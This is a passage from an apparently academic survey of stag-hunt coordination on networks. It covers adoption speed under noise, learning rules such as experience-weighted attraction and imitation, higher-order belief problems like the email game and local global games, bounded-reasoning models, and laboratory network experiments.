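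The height μ of the string above the diagonal at ½ also puts an upper limit on the waiting time. On regular networks, half the population adopts within 0.42/μ revisions per agent on average. On arbitrary networks the limit is 1/μ, with each agent weighted by its number of links.

Kreindler and Young show that if the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the payoff gain is more than 83 per cent (θ below about 0.35), half of any network adopts in a time that does not depend on the network's size or shape. With the same error rate and a gain of at least 150 per cent (θ of 0.29 or less), the average time to reach that point is below 80 revisions per agent. When the gain is 200 per cent, it is at most 55. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week, and choose the best response nine times out of ten while nobody has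 yet adopted, the new technology is in wide use within seven months.

These are loose upper limits. The limit for arbitrary networks is always at least 2 divided by the error rate, which is 40 revisions at 5 per cent, and many networks are much quicker. The condition for these limits to hold is close to the condition for having no trap. At θ = 0.3, an error rate of 5 per cent means βK = 9.8, just under the 11 at which the trap appears. If noise is high enough for the average-behaviour equation to have no trap, no arrangement of links can create one, except in a narrow range near the threshold. Kreindler and Young also obtain such limits for other kinds of noise, including normally distributed shocks to payoffs.

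Arieli and colleagues extend the result to one-way links, to networks that change over time and to several competing innovations, and they count each agent equally. Their argument replaces the response curve with a straight line below it. At θ = 0.3 and βK = 8, with payoffs again averaged over neighbours, the line describes an agent that chooses stag with 95 per cent probability in 7.6 per cent of its revisions and copies a randomly chosen neighbour in the rest. Agents that follow the original curve hunt stag at least as often as these imitators do.

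Each imitator's action traces back through a chain of copies to either a coin toss or the initial choice of hare. On any network, the expected share of actions that trace back to a toss is 1 − exp(−0.076t) after t revisions per agent. This share passes one half after about 9 revisions and reaches 90 per cent after 30. At any point, the expected share of stag hunters is 0.95 times this share.

The actual share of adopters can differ from the expected share because many agents may have copied the same toss. Arieli and colleagues use a result from probability theory to bound that risk. In this example, half the population adopts within 174 revisions per agent on average, whatever the network. On large regular networks, the limit falls to about 10.

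In a star, unlike a regular network, every link runs to the hub. The hub therefore accounts for half of the total degree, so by Kreindler and Young's weighted count the star is half adopted when only the hub has adopted. Arieli and colleagues prove that large stars adopt quickly even when the response curve would trap a dense regular network, because the outer agents respond only to the hub. But they also follow the hub back when it errs. On large regular networks, by contrast, high adoption lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the population, as long as the line has a positive starting height.

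### Getting there and staying there

Noise can help the process reach the risk-dominant equilibrium sooner. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that sharper choices and extra links always raise that equilibrium's long-run probability, because the proof concerns where the process spends its time, not how soon it arrives. The 14-agent networks at θ = 0.3 show both results when they start from all hare.

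| Network of 14 agents | β | Long-run probability of all stag | Average revisions per agent until half hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.28 | under 5 |
| Ring with second neighbours | 2 | 0.95 | under 11 |
| Complete network | 2 | above 0.999 | about 154,000 |
| Complete network | 0.62 | 0.95 | under 13 |

The last two rows differ only in how rational the agents are. Lowering β from 2 to 0.62 reduces the group's long-run time at all stag by about 5 per cent, but eliminates nearly all of the wait to get there. The less rational agents do better unless the group starts at stag or plays for a very long time.

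The complete network is slow because its agents add up payoffs over 13 neighbours, which makes the payoff difference between stag and hare larger. If they averaged their payoffs instead, with β at 4, half of them would be playing stag within 5 revisions per agent, as on the ring, but all of them would be playing stag only 38 per cent of the time.

A small group can be both fast and reliable, since all three kinds of network reach a 95 per cent probability of unanimous stag at βK of about 8, well below the trap. A larger dense group has to choose between speed and reliability. The βK it needs for 95 per cent unanimity rises with the number of agents and, at θ = 0.3, passes 11 at about 110 agents. Above that size, a dense group that is nearly always unanimous also risks getting stuck at hare if it starts there. A group that can tolerate a few deviants avoids this problem, because at βK = 8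 about 99.6 per cent of agents hunt stag, whatever the group's size.

Delay is a failure only when the long-run outcome is better than the current one. At θ = 0.7 the same figures apply with the actions swapped, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is all hare. A complete network of 14 agents with β = 2 that starts at all stag keeps a stag majority for about 154,000 revisions per agent on average. On the ring, half the agents are hunting hare within five revisions per agent.

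## Learning from the past: memory, reinforcement and imitation

The agents discussed so far respond only to what their neighbours are doing now. A myopic best responder whose neighbour has hunted stag for a year will switch to hare if that neighbour hunts hare once. Agents who remember past play can avoid this, but their behaviour depends on what they remember and how they use it.

### Two ways to use a record

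In fictitious play, an agent forecasts its neighbours' behaviour from the share of past rounds in which they hunted stag, and plays the best response to that forecast. In reinforcement learning, an agent looks only at its own results and repeats actions that have given it high payoffs.

Two neighbours who best respond at the same time can swap actions forever, but they can stop swapping if each responds to the other's whole record of play. Suppose one starts with stag and the other with hare, at θ = 0.3. Each copies the other in round 2, as before. By then each has seen the other hunt stag half the time, which is above 0.3, so both hunt stag from round 3 onwards. At θ = 0.7, half the time is too little stag hunting, and both settle on hare. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, note that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium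 in practically every game with two players and two actions.

The two rules can give opposite advice. Take an agent with one neighbour, θ = 0.3 and a memory of five rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's action | stag | stag | stag | hare | hare |
| Agent's action | hare | hare | hare | stag | stag |
| Agent's payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| What the other action would have paid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

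Under fictitious play, the agent would choose stag, because its neighbour hunted stag in 60 per cent of the rounds. Under reinforcement learning, it would choose hare, because it lost 0.3 each time it tried stag and has never lost anything with hare. The three rounds in which stag would have earned 0.7 don't affect this second choice, since the agent was hunting hare at the time.

### One formula for both

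Colin Camerer and Teck Hua Ho combined the two rules in experience-weighted attraction. Each agent keeps a score, or attraction, Q for each action, and a measure of its experience, N. After round t, in the notation of Pangallo and colleagues,

N(t) = (1 − α)(1 − κ)N(t − 1) + 1

Q(t) = [(1 − α)N(t − 1)Q(t − 1) + w × π(t)] / N(t)

where π(t) is what the action would have paid against the neighbours' actual choices in that round. The weight w is 1 if the agent played the action and δ if it did not. The agent then chooses by the logit rule, with attractions in place of current payoffs.

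The formula has four parameters, and the first three lie between 0 and 1. Memory loss, α, is the share of each attraction that is lost each round. The weight on forgone payoffs, δ, determines how much the agent learns from actions it did not take. The parameter κ determines whether attractions are averages of past payoffs (κ = 0) or running totals (κ = 1). The rationality parameter, β, has its usual meaning.

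| Rule | α | δ | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1 | any | infinite |
| Fictitious play | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Reinforcement by average payoff | any | 0 | 0 | any |
| Reinforcement by total payoff | any | 0 | 1 | any |

With running totals and no forgetting, the agent in the example gives hare an attraction of 0 and stag an attraction of −0.6 + 2.1δ, so it leans towards stag once δ exceeds 0.29. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were mostly around 0.5, and the data generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, which includes fictitious play.

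An agent with δ = 0.5 would lean towards stag here, but only because hare's payoff counts as 0. Adding 1 to every payoff would change no best response, but hare would then lead by 4.0 to 3.95. Whenever δ is below 1, the agent's choice depends on what it counts as a gain or a loss.

### When only the risk-dominant option survives

Guo (2023) puts such agents on a network in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*. Payoffs accumulate, attractions fade at a rate ψ, and each agent splits its play between the two actions according to the logit rule. Guo proves that play settles into a fixed pattern from almost any starting point, because an agent never becomes less inclined towards an action when a neighbour leans towards it.

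If the agents are noisy or forgetful enough, then in every long-run pattern each agent chooses the risk-dominant option more than half the time, whatever the network and wherever they start. Noise and forgetting both flatten the agents' preferences until each neighbour seems to choose almost at random, and the risk-dominant option is by definition the better choice against someone who picks either option with equal probability. In one of Guo's examples with a high forgetting rate, though, the agents choose the risk-dominant option 82 to 90 per cent of the time, so neighbours still mismatch in about a quarter of their encounters.

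When agents count forgone payoffs in full (δ = 1), the quantal response equation gives the turning point on a K-regular network, with β/ψ in place of β. Halving the forgetting rate therefore has the same effect as doubling β. At θ = 0.3, a group that starts at all hare gets stuck there if βK/ψ is above about 11. With four neighbours and β = 2, the group escapes to stag when ψ = 1 but stays near all hare when ψ = ½. At θ = 0.7, the longer memory lets a group that starts at all stag stay there.

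Memory has this effect only because payoffs accumulate. Pangallo and colleagues show that if attractions are averages and δ = 1, the speed of forgetting does not affect where play can settle in a two-player coordination game.

### More patterns than equilibria

At the other extreme, when agents choose very accurately or forget very slowly, the possible patterns depend on δ and on how much a mismatch lowers payoffs. Guo's payoffs differ slightly from the stag hunt's because a mismatch must give a lower payoff than either kind of match.

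Suppose eight agents stand in a ring and each interacts with the two nearest agents on either side. They use two equally good names in the order dax, dax, wug, wug, dax, dax, wug, wug. In each round, an agent earns 1 for each neighbour it matches and 0 for each it doesn't. Each agent matches only one of its four neighbours and would match three if it alone switched, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. But agents who learn purely by reinforcement (δ = 0) stay there, because each earns 1 per round from its current name, which keeps that name attractive, and never finds out what the other name would have earned. If all of them used one name, each would earn 4 per round.

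Large penalties for mismatches have the opposite effect. The two linked triangles, one saying "dax" and the other "wug", are in a Nash equilibrium. But if the penalty for a mismatch is 3, each agent on the connecting link has two matches and one mismatch and loses 1 per round. A pure reinforcement learner won't keep repeating an action that loses, so the split is no longer a long-run pattern.

In Guo's general result, if the product of the two payoffs for matching exceeds the product of the two payoffs for mismatching, every strict Nash equilibrium survives. Other patterns may survive too, and a lower δ allows more of them. If the product for mismatching is larger, only Nash equilibria survive, and a low δ may eliminate some of them. Pangallo and colleagues find a similar boundary in a two-player coordination game without forgetting, where play can settle on a permanent mismatch only when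 δ is below 1/5.

### One forgetful agent

The number of patterns can rise when agents become more forgetful. Guo gives an example on the same two triangles, with δ = 1 and payoffs that amount to θ = 0.7. If all six agents have a forgetting rate of 0.5, there are two patterns, all stag and all hare. Raising the rate to 15 for one of the agents at the join gives three patterns, while raising it to 15 for all six leaves only the pattern favouring hare.

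In the additional pattern, the forgetful agent's triangle hunts hare and the other triangle hunts stag. Best responders could not sustain this, because the stag hunter at the join would have only two stag hunters among its three neighbours, too few at θ = 0.7. But the forgetful agent's bad memory makes it hunt stag 18 per cent of the time, so on average 2.18 of the three neighbours hunt stag. That is 73 per cent, just enough for the other triangle to keep the better convention.

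The effect depends on the agents forgetting at different rates. If all six forgot at the same rate, any rate high enough to unsettle the hare hunter would also unsettle the stag hunters.

Differences between agents also decide which pattern a group reaches. Guo shows that when the options are equally good and the agents start out nearly indifferent, the group follows a weighted average of their initial leanings. Agents with better memories have more weight, and agents with sharper choices or more central positions usually do too. In a star of three agents where one outer agent has sharper choices and a better memory, that agent's weight is 0.53, compared with 0.32 for the hub and 0.15 for the other outer agent. In 100,000 simulations on random networks of 100 agents, the weighted average correctly predicted the group's choice about 85 per cent of the time.

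Stubborn agents can even spread the payoff-dominant option where best responders could not. If hare hunters choose almost at random, about half of them play stag at any moment. A wavering agent with a share s of hare-leaning neighbours then sees a share 1 − s/2 of its neighbours playing stag. At θ = 0.7 it therefore joins them if s is below 0.6, whereas Morris's condition for best responders requires s to be below 0.3. On a line, s is ½ at the border, so stag could spread. The argument requires each agent to become accurate only after it has settled on stag, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

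### Copying the most successful neighbour

An agent may also learn from other agents' results. Under the imitate-the-best rule, it adopts the action of whichever agent in view earned the most in the last round. The agent does not need to know the game's payoffs, and the rule can lead to the payoff-dominant convention where best response would not.

When three adjacent stag hunters are on a ring of hare hunters and θ = 0.7, the middle one earns 0.6, the outer two earn −0.4 each, and every hare hunter earns 0. Under best response, the outer two switch to hare, and then the middle one does too. Under imitation, the outer two keep hunting stag because they see the middle one earning 0.6. The hare hunters next to them keep hunting hare if they see only their immediate neighbours, because the only stag hunter they see earns −0.4.

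If agents can see two places away, the nearest hare hunters also see the 0.6 and switch. The stag group then grows by one agent at each end per round until it fills the ring. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, prove more generally that if agents see far enough beyond their partners and do not interact too widely, the efficient action is the only one that can spread from a small group to everyone.

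Weidenholzer explains that on a ring where each agent has k neighbours on each side, 2k + 1 adjacent stag hunters are enough for stag hunting to spread. Leaving all stag takes at least one error in every block of 2k + 1 agents. If the ring has more than (2k + 1)² agents, leaving all stag therefore takes more errors than reaching it, which favours all stag in the long run. If each agent has two neighbours in total, this holds for rings of ten or more agents.

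Imitators do not always need to see beyond the agents they interact with. On a ring where each agent has two neighbours on each side, the middle two of four adjacent stag hunters earn 0.2 each at θ = 0.7. The hare hunters at the border interact with one of them and can see that payoff. A somewhat larger neighbourhood on a ring thus helps imitators, provided the population is large. But *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) models firms where payoffs depend on the lowest effort among colleagues. In this model, inefficient conventions arise on every network if agents see only those they work with.

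Guo argues that the benefit comes from attending to the best result, and that agents who imitate the best average still end up at the risk-dominant option. This is true when every agent plays every other. In a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, however, agents meet one random partner per round, and even those who copy the best average reach the payoff-dominant option, because two stag hunters who happen to meet earn the top payoff, with no hare hunters to lower it.

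### A million simulated rings

These theorems cover special cases and vanishingly rare errors. To fill the gaps, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran 1,118,149 simulations of imitators on rings of 20 to 60 agents. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds and drew its settings at random, including the number of potential partners, how far agents could see, the chance of meeting each partner in a round, and an error rate between 1 and 10 per cent. Payoffs were fixed at the equivalent of θ = 0.58. Of the time when all agents chose the same action, they measured the share spent on the efficient one.

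More interaction made the efficient convention less likely, whether it came from more potential partners or from meeting them more often.

| | Agents see beyond their partners | Agents do not |
|---|---|---|
| They meet only some partners each round | 85.5% | 51.7% |
| They meet all partners every round | 63.9% | 26.4% |

When agents saw beyond their partners and the ring had more than (2k + 1)² agents, the figure was 99.2 per cent. Only about one run in nine met the size condition, which explains why larger neighbourhoods did harm here, although they can help in the theory. Higher error rates slightly favoured the efficient convention. The rules for breaking ties and timing revisions made no difference.

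The measure leaves out all the time spent in disagreement, and errors make disagreement common in rings of this size. The starting point still mattered after 200,000 rounds. The efficient share was 74 per cent when most agents began with the efficient action and 37 per cent when most began with the other. The main findings held when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues controlled for the starting point.

Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, likewise found that imitators on random networks settle on the payoff-dominant option over the risk-dominant one only when links are sparse. Best responders chose the risk-dominant option at every density. But imitators had more trouble coordinating on a single option. In a pure convention game with 1,000 agents, best responders could all agree with as few as four neighbours each, while imitators sometimes got stuck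 using both options even with 60.

### What a longer memory does

Longer memory can help imitators reach the efficient convention. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a result that imitators who remember far enough back choose it even when everyone plays everyone, a setting in which imitators with short memories fail. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that longer recall can also change which equilibrium more sophisticated learners reach, even if nothing else about their learning changes. Agents with longer recall can always ignore the oldest round, so every outcome possible with shorter recall remains possible, and new ones may appear.

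In fictitious play, longer memory gives each new round less weight, which protects a convention against accidents. At θ = 0.3, an agent that remembers five rounds keeps hunting stag until its neighbour has hunted hare in four of them, whereas a best responder switches to hare after one.

The same steadiness also preserves outdated information. Suppose two agents have hunted hare together for 100 rounds at θ = 0.7, and one of them switches to stag for good. A best responder follows after one round, and an agent with a five-round memory after four. An agent that remembers everything follows only after 234 rounds, when stag makes up more than 70 per cent of the play it remembers. By then the agent that switched first has lost 164 in payoff, and it needs another 546 rounds of hunting stag together to recover the loss.

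## Reasoning about what neighbours believe

Agents who face a game for the first time have no past play to learn from, so they have to predict their neighbours' actions from what those neighbours probably know and what they expect of others. In a stag hunt where nobody is sure that stag is worth hunting, perfect reasoning can rule out hunting it, and agents who stop after a few steps of reasoning sometimes do better.

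### Two generals and a lost message

The classic example comes from *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989). *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) gives a version with two generals who face an enemy that is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the enemy is weak, each general earns 1 when both attack, a general who attacks alone loses 2, and a general who holds back earns 0. This is a stag hunt with θ = 2/3 and all payoffs tripled. If the enemy is strong, a general who attacks loses 2 whatever the other does.

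Only the first general learns which enemy they face. If the enemy is weak, the first general's computer emails the second general's, which sends a confirmation, which the first computer confirms, and so on. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

With ε = 0.01, a weak enemy sets off about 100 messages on average. The generals nevertheless never attack, for the following reasons.

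- A first general whose computer has sent nothing knows that the enemy is strong, and holds back.
- A second general who has received nothing thinks that the enemy is strong with probability 0.99, and holds back.
- A first general whose computer has sent one message and received no reply knows that the enemy is weak. Either the message or the reply got lost, and the chance that it was the message is 0.5025. In that case the second general holds back. An attack therefore succeeds with a probability below ½, when it needs 2/3, so the first general holds back too.
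- A second general who has received one message faces the same odds about the first, and the argument repeats for every number of messages.

After 50 messages each, both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers. But they lack common knowledge, which requires infinitely many layers. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

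The argument depends on θ. At θ = 0.3, a general who thought the other would attack with probability 0.4975 would also attack, and the chain would break at its third step. Reasoning about beliefs thus threatens the payoff-dominant equilibrium mainly when that equilibrium is not risk-dominant. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a similar pattern in global games, where players observe the payoffs with a small error. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) recounts that the risk-dominant equilibrium is then the only prediction for fully rational players, however small the error.

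The generals' chain of doubts has an exact counterpart on a network. *Interaction Games* (Morris, 1997) places players on a circle, with the same payoffs as the generals. Investing is never worthwhile for one player, and everyone knows who that is. At θ = 2/3, this player's refusal spreads from neighbour to neighbour, as hare spreads along a line by best responses, until nobody on the circle invests. The odd-numbered players correspond to the different things that one general might know, and the even-numbered players to what the other might know.

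### Why seeing further does not help on a line

Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, combine uncertainty about the payoffs with a network. The state is high or low with equal probability. An agent who hunts stag gains g if the state is high and every one of its neighbours also hunts stag, and otherwise loses c. Hare pays 0. Stag is therefore the better choice if the agent gives a probability of at least

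q = c/(g + c)

to the state being high and all its neighbours hunting stag. With g = 1 and c = 4, q is 0.8. These payoffs are harsher than in the ordinary stag hunt, where a share θ of the neighbours is enough.

Each agent receives one private signal, which is correct with probability p, and then sees the signals of everyone within r steps. The examples here use p = 0.7 and r = 100, so an agent on a line sees 201 signals. If the state is high, about 141 of them are favourable, which puts the odds of a high state above 10²⁹ to 1.

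But an agent also needs confidence in its neighbours, which Rospuskova and colleagues define level by level. An agent has first-level q-belief if it gives the high state a probability of at least q. It has second-level q-belief if it gives a probability of at least q to the state being high and all its neighbours having first-level q-belief. Each further level is defined in the same way from the level below, and an agent with q-belief at every level has network q-belief. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that hunting stag exactly when one has network q-belief is an equilibrium, and that no agent hunts stag without it in any equilibrium. If network q-belief is impossible, everyone hunts hare.

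On a line, it is impossible whenever q is above p, for any r. The case r = 1 shows why. Each agent sees three signals, its own and those of its two immediate neighbours. Let + denote a favourable signal and − an unfavourable one, and let q = 0.8.

- An agent who sees − − − thinks that the state is probably low, and hunts hare.
- Suppose an agent sees + − −. Its neighbour on the right sees − −, plus one signal that the agent cannot see. Even if the state is high, that signal is unfavourable with probability 0.3, in which case the neighbour sees − − − and hunts hare. The agent therefore gives a successful hunt a probability of at most 0.7, which is below 0.8, and hunts hare.
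- An agent who sees + + − reasons in the same way that its neighbour may see + − −.
- An agent who sees + + + reasons that its neighbour may see + + −, and hunts hare as well.

With r = 100 the chain has 201 steps instead of three, but the neighbour still sees only one signal that the agent does not, and that signal still has a 0.3 chance of being unfavourable. Even an agent who sees 201 favourable signals hunts hare. Distance along the line has the same role here as the number of messages between the generals.

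Stag hunting can survive on the line if q is low enough. Suppose that agents hunt stag when at least 60 per cent of their signals are favourable. An agent exactly at this threshold cannot be sure that its two neighbours also reach it. But each neighbour reaches it if the one signal that the neighbour sees and the agent doesn't is favourable, so in the high state both do with probability at least 0.7², or 0.49. For any q below 0.49 and a large enough r, there is therefore an equilibrium in which nearly everyone hunts stag in the high state. Neither argument settles what happens for q between 0.49 and 0.7.

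### Why the grid is different

On a square grid with r = 100, each agent sees 20,201 signals, and each neighbour sees 201 that the agent does not. The agent can predict the average of these 201 signals, though not any single one. In the high state, the chance that fewer than 60 per cent of the 201 are favourable is below one in 500.

Agents still can't rely on a simple count of favourable signals. Suppose they hunted stag whenever at least 60 per cent of their signals were favourable, and one agent had exactly 60 per cent. The 201 signals that it sees and its neighbour doesn't might all be favourable. The neighbour sees 201 other signals instead, of which about 141 would typically be favourable, so it almost certainly falls short of 60 per cent.

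Rospuskova and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, which requires a high enough share of favourable signals in every sizeable region formed by the overlap of several agents' views. An agent who meets the condition knows that, in any region a neighbour must check, the part they both see has enough favourable signals. The part that only the neighbour sees is either empty or large, and a large part nearly always has about 70 per cent favourable signals, so the neighbour almost certainly meets the condition too. There are at most (2r + 1)⁴ regions to check, and the chance that the unseen part of any one has too few favourable signals falls exponentially with r, so the total risk goes to zero as r grows.

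For any q below 1, if r is large enough, the grid therefore has an equilibrium in which each agent almost certainly hunts stag in the high state and hare in the low state. Everyone always hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so efficient coordination is possible but not guaranteed.

A small change to the network can remove the good equilibrium. If a line of 2r + 1 agents is attached to the grid at one point and q is above p, the chain of doubts runs along that line, and the agent at the junction never hunts stag. Because one reluctant neighbour is enough to make a hunt fail, its neighbours never hunt stag either, and the effect spreads across the whole grid.

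The agents in this model are fully rational and share their signals honestly. On the line, they coordinate inefficiently even when the odds favour stag by 10²⁹ to 1. This happens because they can see only a limited distance but can follow the argument through hundreds of steps.

### Agents who stop after a few steps

Models of limited reasoning sort agents into levels. An agent at level 0 does not reason strategically, and *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) notes that modellers often have it choose at random or pick whatever option stands out. In the level-k model, an agent at any higher level assumes its neighbours are exactly one level below it and plays the best response. In Camerer, Ho and Chong's *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, an agent expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in the proportions in which they occur. They find that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning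 fits the data from many games.

Strzalecki applies both models to the mail game, assuming that a level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 general therefore expects the other general to attack, worries only about the enemy, and attacks after sending or receiving a single message. In the level-k model, a level-2 first general who has sent one message thinks the second general probably received nothing and is holding back, so the first general waits for a second message. In a cognitive hierarchy, the level-2 general also allows for a level-0 partner, who attacks regardless. Attacking is worthwhile if the probability of a level-0 partner is at least about 0.34.

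The table gives the number of messages each general's computer must have sent before that general attacks. The calculations use ε = 0.01 and, for the cognitive hierarchy, Poisson-distributed levels with a mean of 1.5.

| Level | Level-k: first general | Level-k: second general | Cognitive hierarchy: first general | Cognitive hierarchy: second general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
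| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

In the level-k model, the number of messages an agent requires keeps rising with its level, so for any number of messages some agents reason deeply enough to hold back. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the requirement stops rising at two. Strzalecki proves that a fixed number of messages is enough for every level as long as agents at higher levels do not become ever more certain that the other agent is just one level below them. Coordination therefore depends on what agents believe about others' limits, not only on having limits. It survives even if some agents reason without limit, provided they make up less than a third of the population and know their own share.

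In an experiment that Colin Camerer described in 2003, shallow reasoning helped players coordinate at first, but the benefit faded with experience. People played a version of the mail game with a cap on the number of messages. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. As they kept playing with new partners, the number of messages they wanted before attacking rose until it passed the cap. Strzalecki suggests that the players may have revised their beliefs about the others or thought the game through more deeply.

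### Three levels on a line

The same remedy works on the line, where fully rational agents always hunt hare. Suppose again that p = 0.7, r = 100 and q = 0.8, and that the state is high and every agent is at level 2. Each agent believes its neighbours are at level 1, and that they believe their own neighbours are at level 0. Nobody is at level 0, but the outcome depends on what the agents imagine a level-0 agent would do.

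| A level-0 agent | A level-1 agent | A level-2 agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| always hunts stag | hunts stag if at least 102 of its 201 signals are favourable | hunts stag if at least 103 are, and sometimes at 102 | practically everyone hunts stag |
| follows its own signal | hunts stag if both neighbours' signals are favourable | hunts stag if its own signal and those two places away are favourable | 34 per cent hunt stag |
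| tosses a coin | hunts hare | hunts hare | everyone hunts hare |
| always hunts hare | hunts hare | hunts hare | everyone hunts hare |

In the first row, a level-1 agent only needs enough evidence that the state is high, and 102 favourable signals are sufficient because they give a probability of 0.93. A level-2 agent has to be confident that its neighbours have at least 102. Each neighbour's view differs from its own by one signal, so an agent with 103 can always be sure that its neighbours have at least 102.

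In the second row, play is mixed. A level-2 agent hunts stag if three particular signals are favourable, which happens with probability 0.7³, or 0.34. Its neighbours are also at level 2, but they use different signals from the ones it expects, and both join it only 24 per cent of the time. Stag hunters lose 2.8 on average. Here shallow reasoning does cause failure, because the agents are wrong about how their neighbours decide. In the third row, a level-1 agent expects both neighbours to hunt stag only a quarter of the time. The fourth row corresponds to a bad equilibrium that Strzalecki finds in the mail game when level-0 generals always hold back.

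If level-0 agents always hunt stag, an agent at level k hunts stag exactly when it has q-belief at the kth level, as Rospuskova and colleagues define it. Each extra level raises the number of favourable signals required by at most one, so an agent at level 20 needs no more than 121. In the high state, it receives at least that many with probability above 99 per cent. Agents at level 202 or above never hunt stag, because doubts about what neighbours believe rule it out for any number of favourable signals.

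### Doubt about the others' depth

*Bounded reasoning and higher-order uncertainty* (Kets, 2011) shows that the generals can coordinate on attacking even if they are not shallow reasoners themselves. They can do so if one of them thinks it likely enough that the other's reasoning stops at some level, even a very high one.

Heifetz and Kets extend the idea to global games. Fully rational players who observe payoffs with a small error have only one reasonable choice if it is common belief that everyone reasons without limit. If that belief holds only up to some high level, both actions can be reasonable again, and they remain so under any further small change in beliefs. According to a follow-up, *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, it is enough that limited reasoning is an "extremely remote rumor", in which someone suspects that someone suspects, and so on, that somebody's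 reasoning is limited. The proof that players must choose the safer action then no longer applies, but these results do not predict that players will choose the better one.

Shallow reasoners may also be able to reach something like common knowledge directly. Kets (2012), in a later version of *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives the example of two people making eye contact across a table. Each believes they have eye contact, believes the other believes it, and so on, without working through the layers one at a time. A public announcement has the same effect. If all agents on the line heard a reliable announcement that the state was high, and knew all the others had heard it, hunting stag together would be an equilibrium at any level of reasoning.

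### When the line does better

The line is at a disadvantage because neighbours' information differs too little to average out. In a pure convention game, the line has the advantage instead. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) study such a game in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, where agents can send private messages up to r steps away. Nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, so any two agents more than 2r steps apart choose independently, and on a large network some fragmentation is unavoidable.

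The agents can keep the share of mismatched links small by following leaders. On the line, each block of 2r + 1 agents has a leader in the middle, who tosses a coin and tells the block which option to choose. Obeying is in every agent's interest. An agent at the border of a block knows what its neighbour inside will do, and has an even chance of matching its neighbour outside whichever option it chooses. Mismatches therefore occur only on links between blocks, and on average on half of those. With r = 100, that is one link in 402. On the grid, Hutchcroft and colleagues use square blocks with sides of r + 1, which have more border links per agent, and one link in 202 is mismatched.

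Leaders fail on networks that branch like a tree, where any group of agents has at least as many links to outsiders as it has members. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that agents can make mismatches rare only if removing a small share of the links would break the network into small communities. Large random networks, in which most agents' surroundings look like a tree, cannot be broken up this way. The proof covers every strategy, including those that no self-interested agent would follow, so better reasoning cannot prevent this failure either.

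Leaders could also make it possible for agents on the line to hunt stag. Suppose that only the leader of each block sees the block's 201 signals, and that it tells the other members to hunt stag if at least 102 are favourable and hare otherwise. A member at the border who hears "stag" is practically certain that the state is high, and therefore that the leader of the next block, who has a separate set of 201 signals, has also said "stag". The member doesn't know whether its own leader counted 141 favourable signals or only 102, so it has no marginal cases to worry about, and the chain of doubts never starts. In the original model, where every agent sees the signals directly, nobody hunts stag in any equilibrium at q = 0.8.

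## What people do in network experiments

Economists have tested these models by seating people at computers, linking them in a network and paying them according to their results in a coordination game. The players usually learn only what their neighbours chose in the last round, which is all the information a myopic agent uses.

### Circles, lattices and closed groups

In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), Claudia Keser, Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Siegfried Berninghaus had some people play in fixed groups of three and others with their neighbours around a circle. The groups of three quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while the circles eventually moved to the risk-dominant one.

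Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, extended the comparison to six versions of the game, with 432 students in Karlsruhe. Two stag hunters earned 90 points each and two hare hunters 80. If a stag hunter met a hare hunter, the stag hunter earned 10 and the hare hunter 60. Unlike in the standard stag hunt, a hare hunter earns more against another hare hunter than against a stag hunter, but the best responses are the same as in a stag hunt with θ = 0.7. In some versions players earned the average of their payoffs against their neighbours. In others they earned only the lowest, so a single hare-hunting neighbour cut a stag hunter's payoff to 10. Eight populations played each version for 20 rounds.

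| Version | Players | Neighbours | Stag in round 1 | Stag over 20 rounds | Populations ever at all stag | Populations ever at all hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff, closed group | 3 | 2 | 71% | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| Lowest payoff, circle | 8 | 2 | 53% | 25% | 1 | 8 |
| Average payoff, closed group | 3 | 2 | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| Average payoff, circle | 8 | 2 | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
| Average payoff, circle | 16 | 4 | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
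| Average payoff, lattice | 16 | 4 | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |

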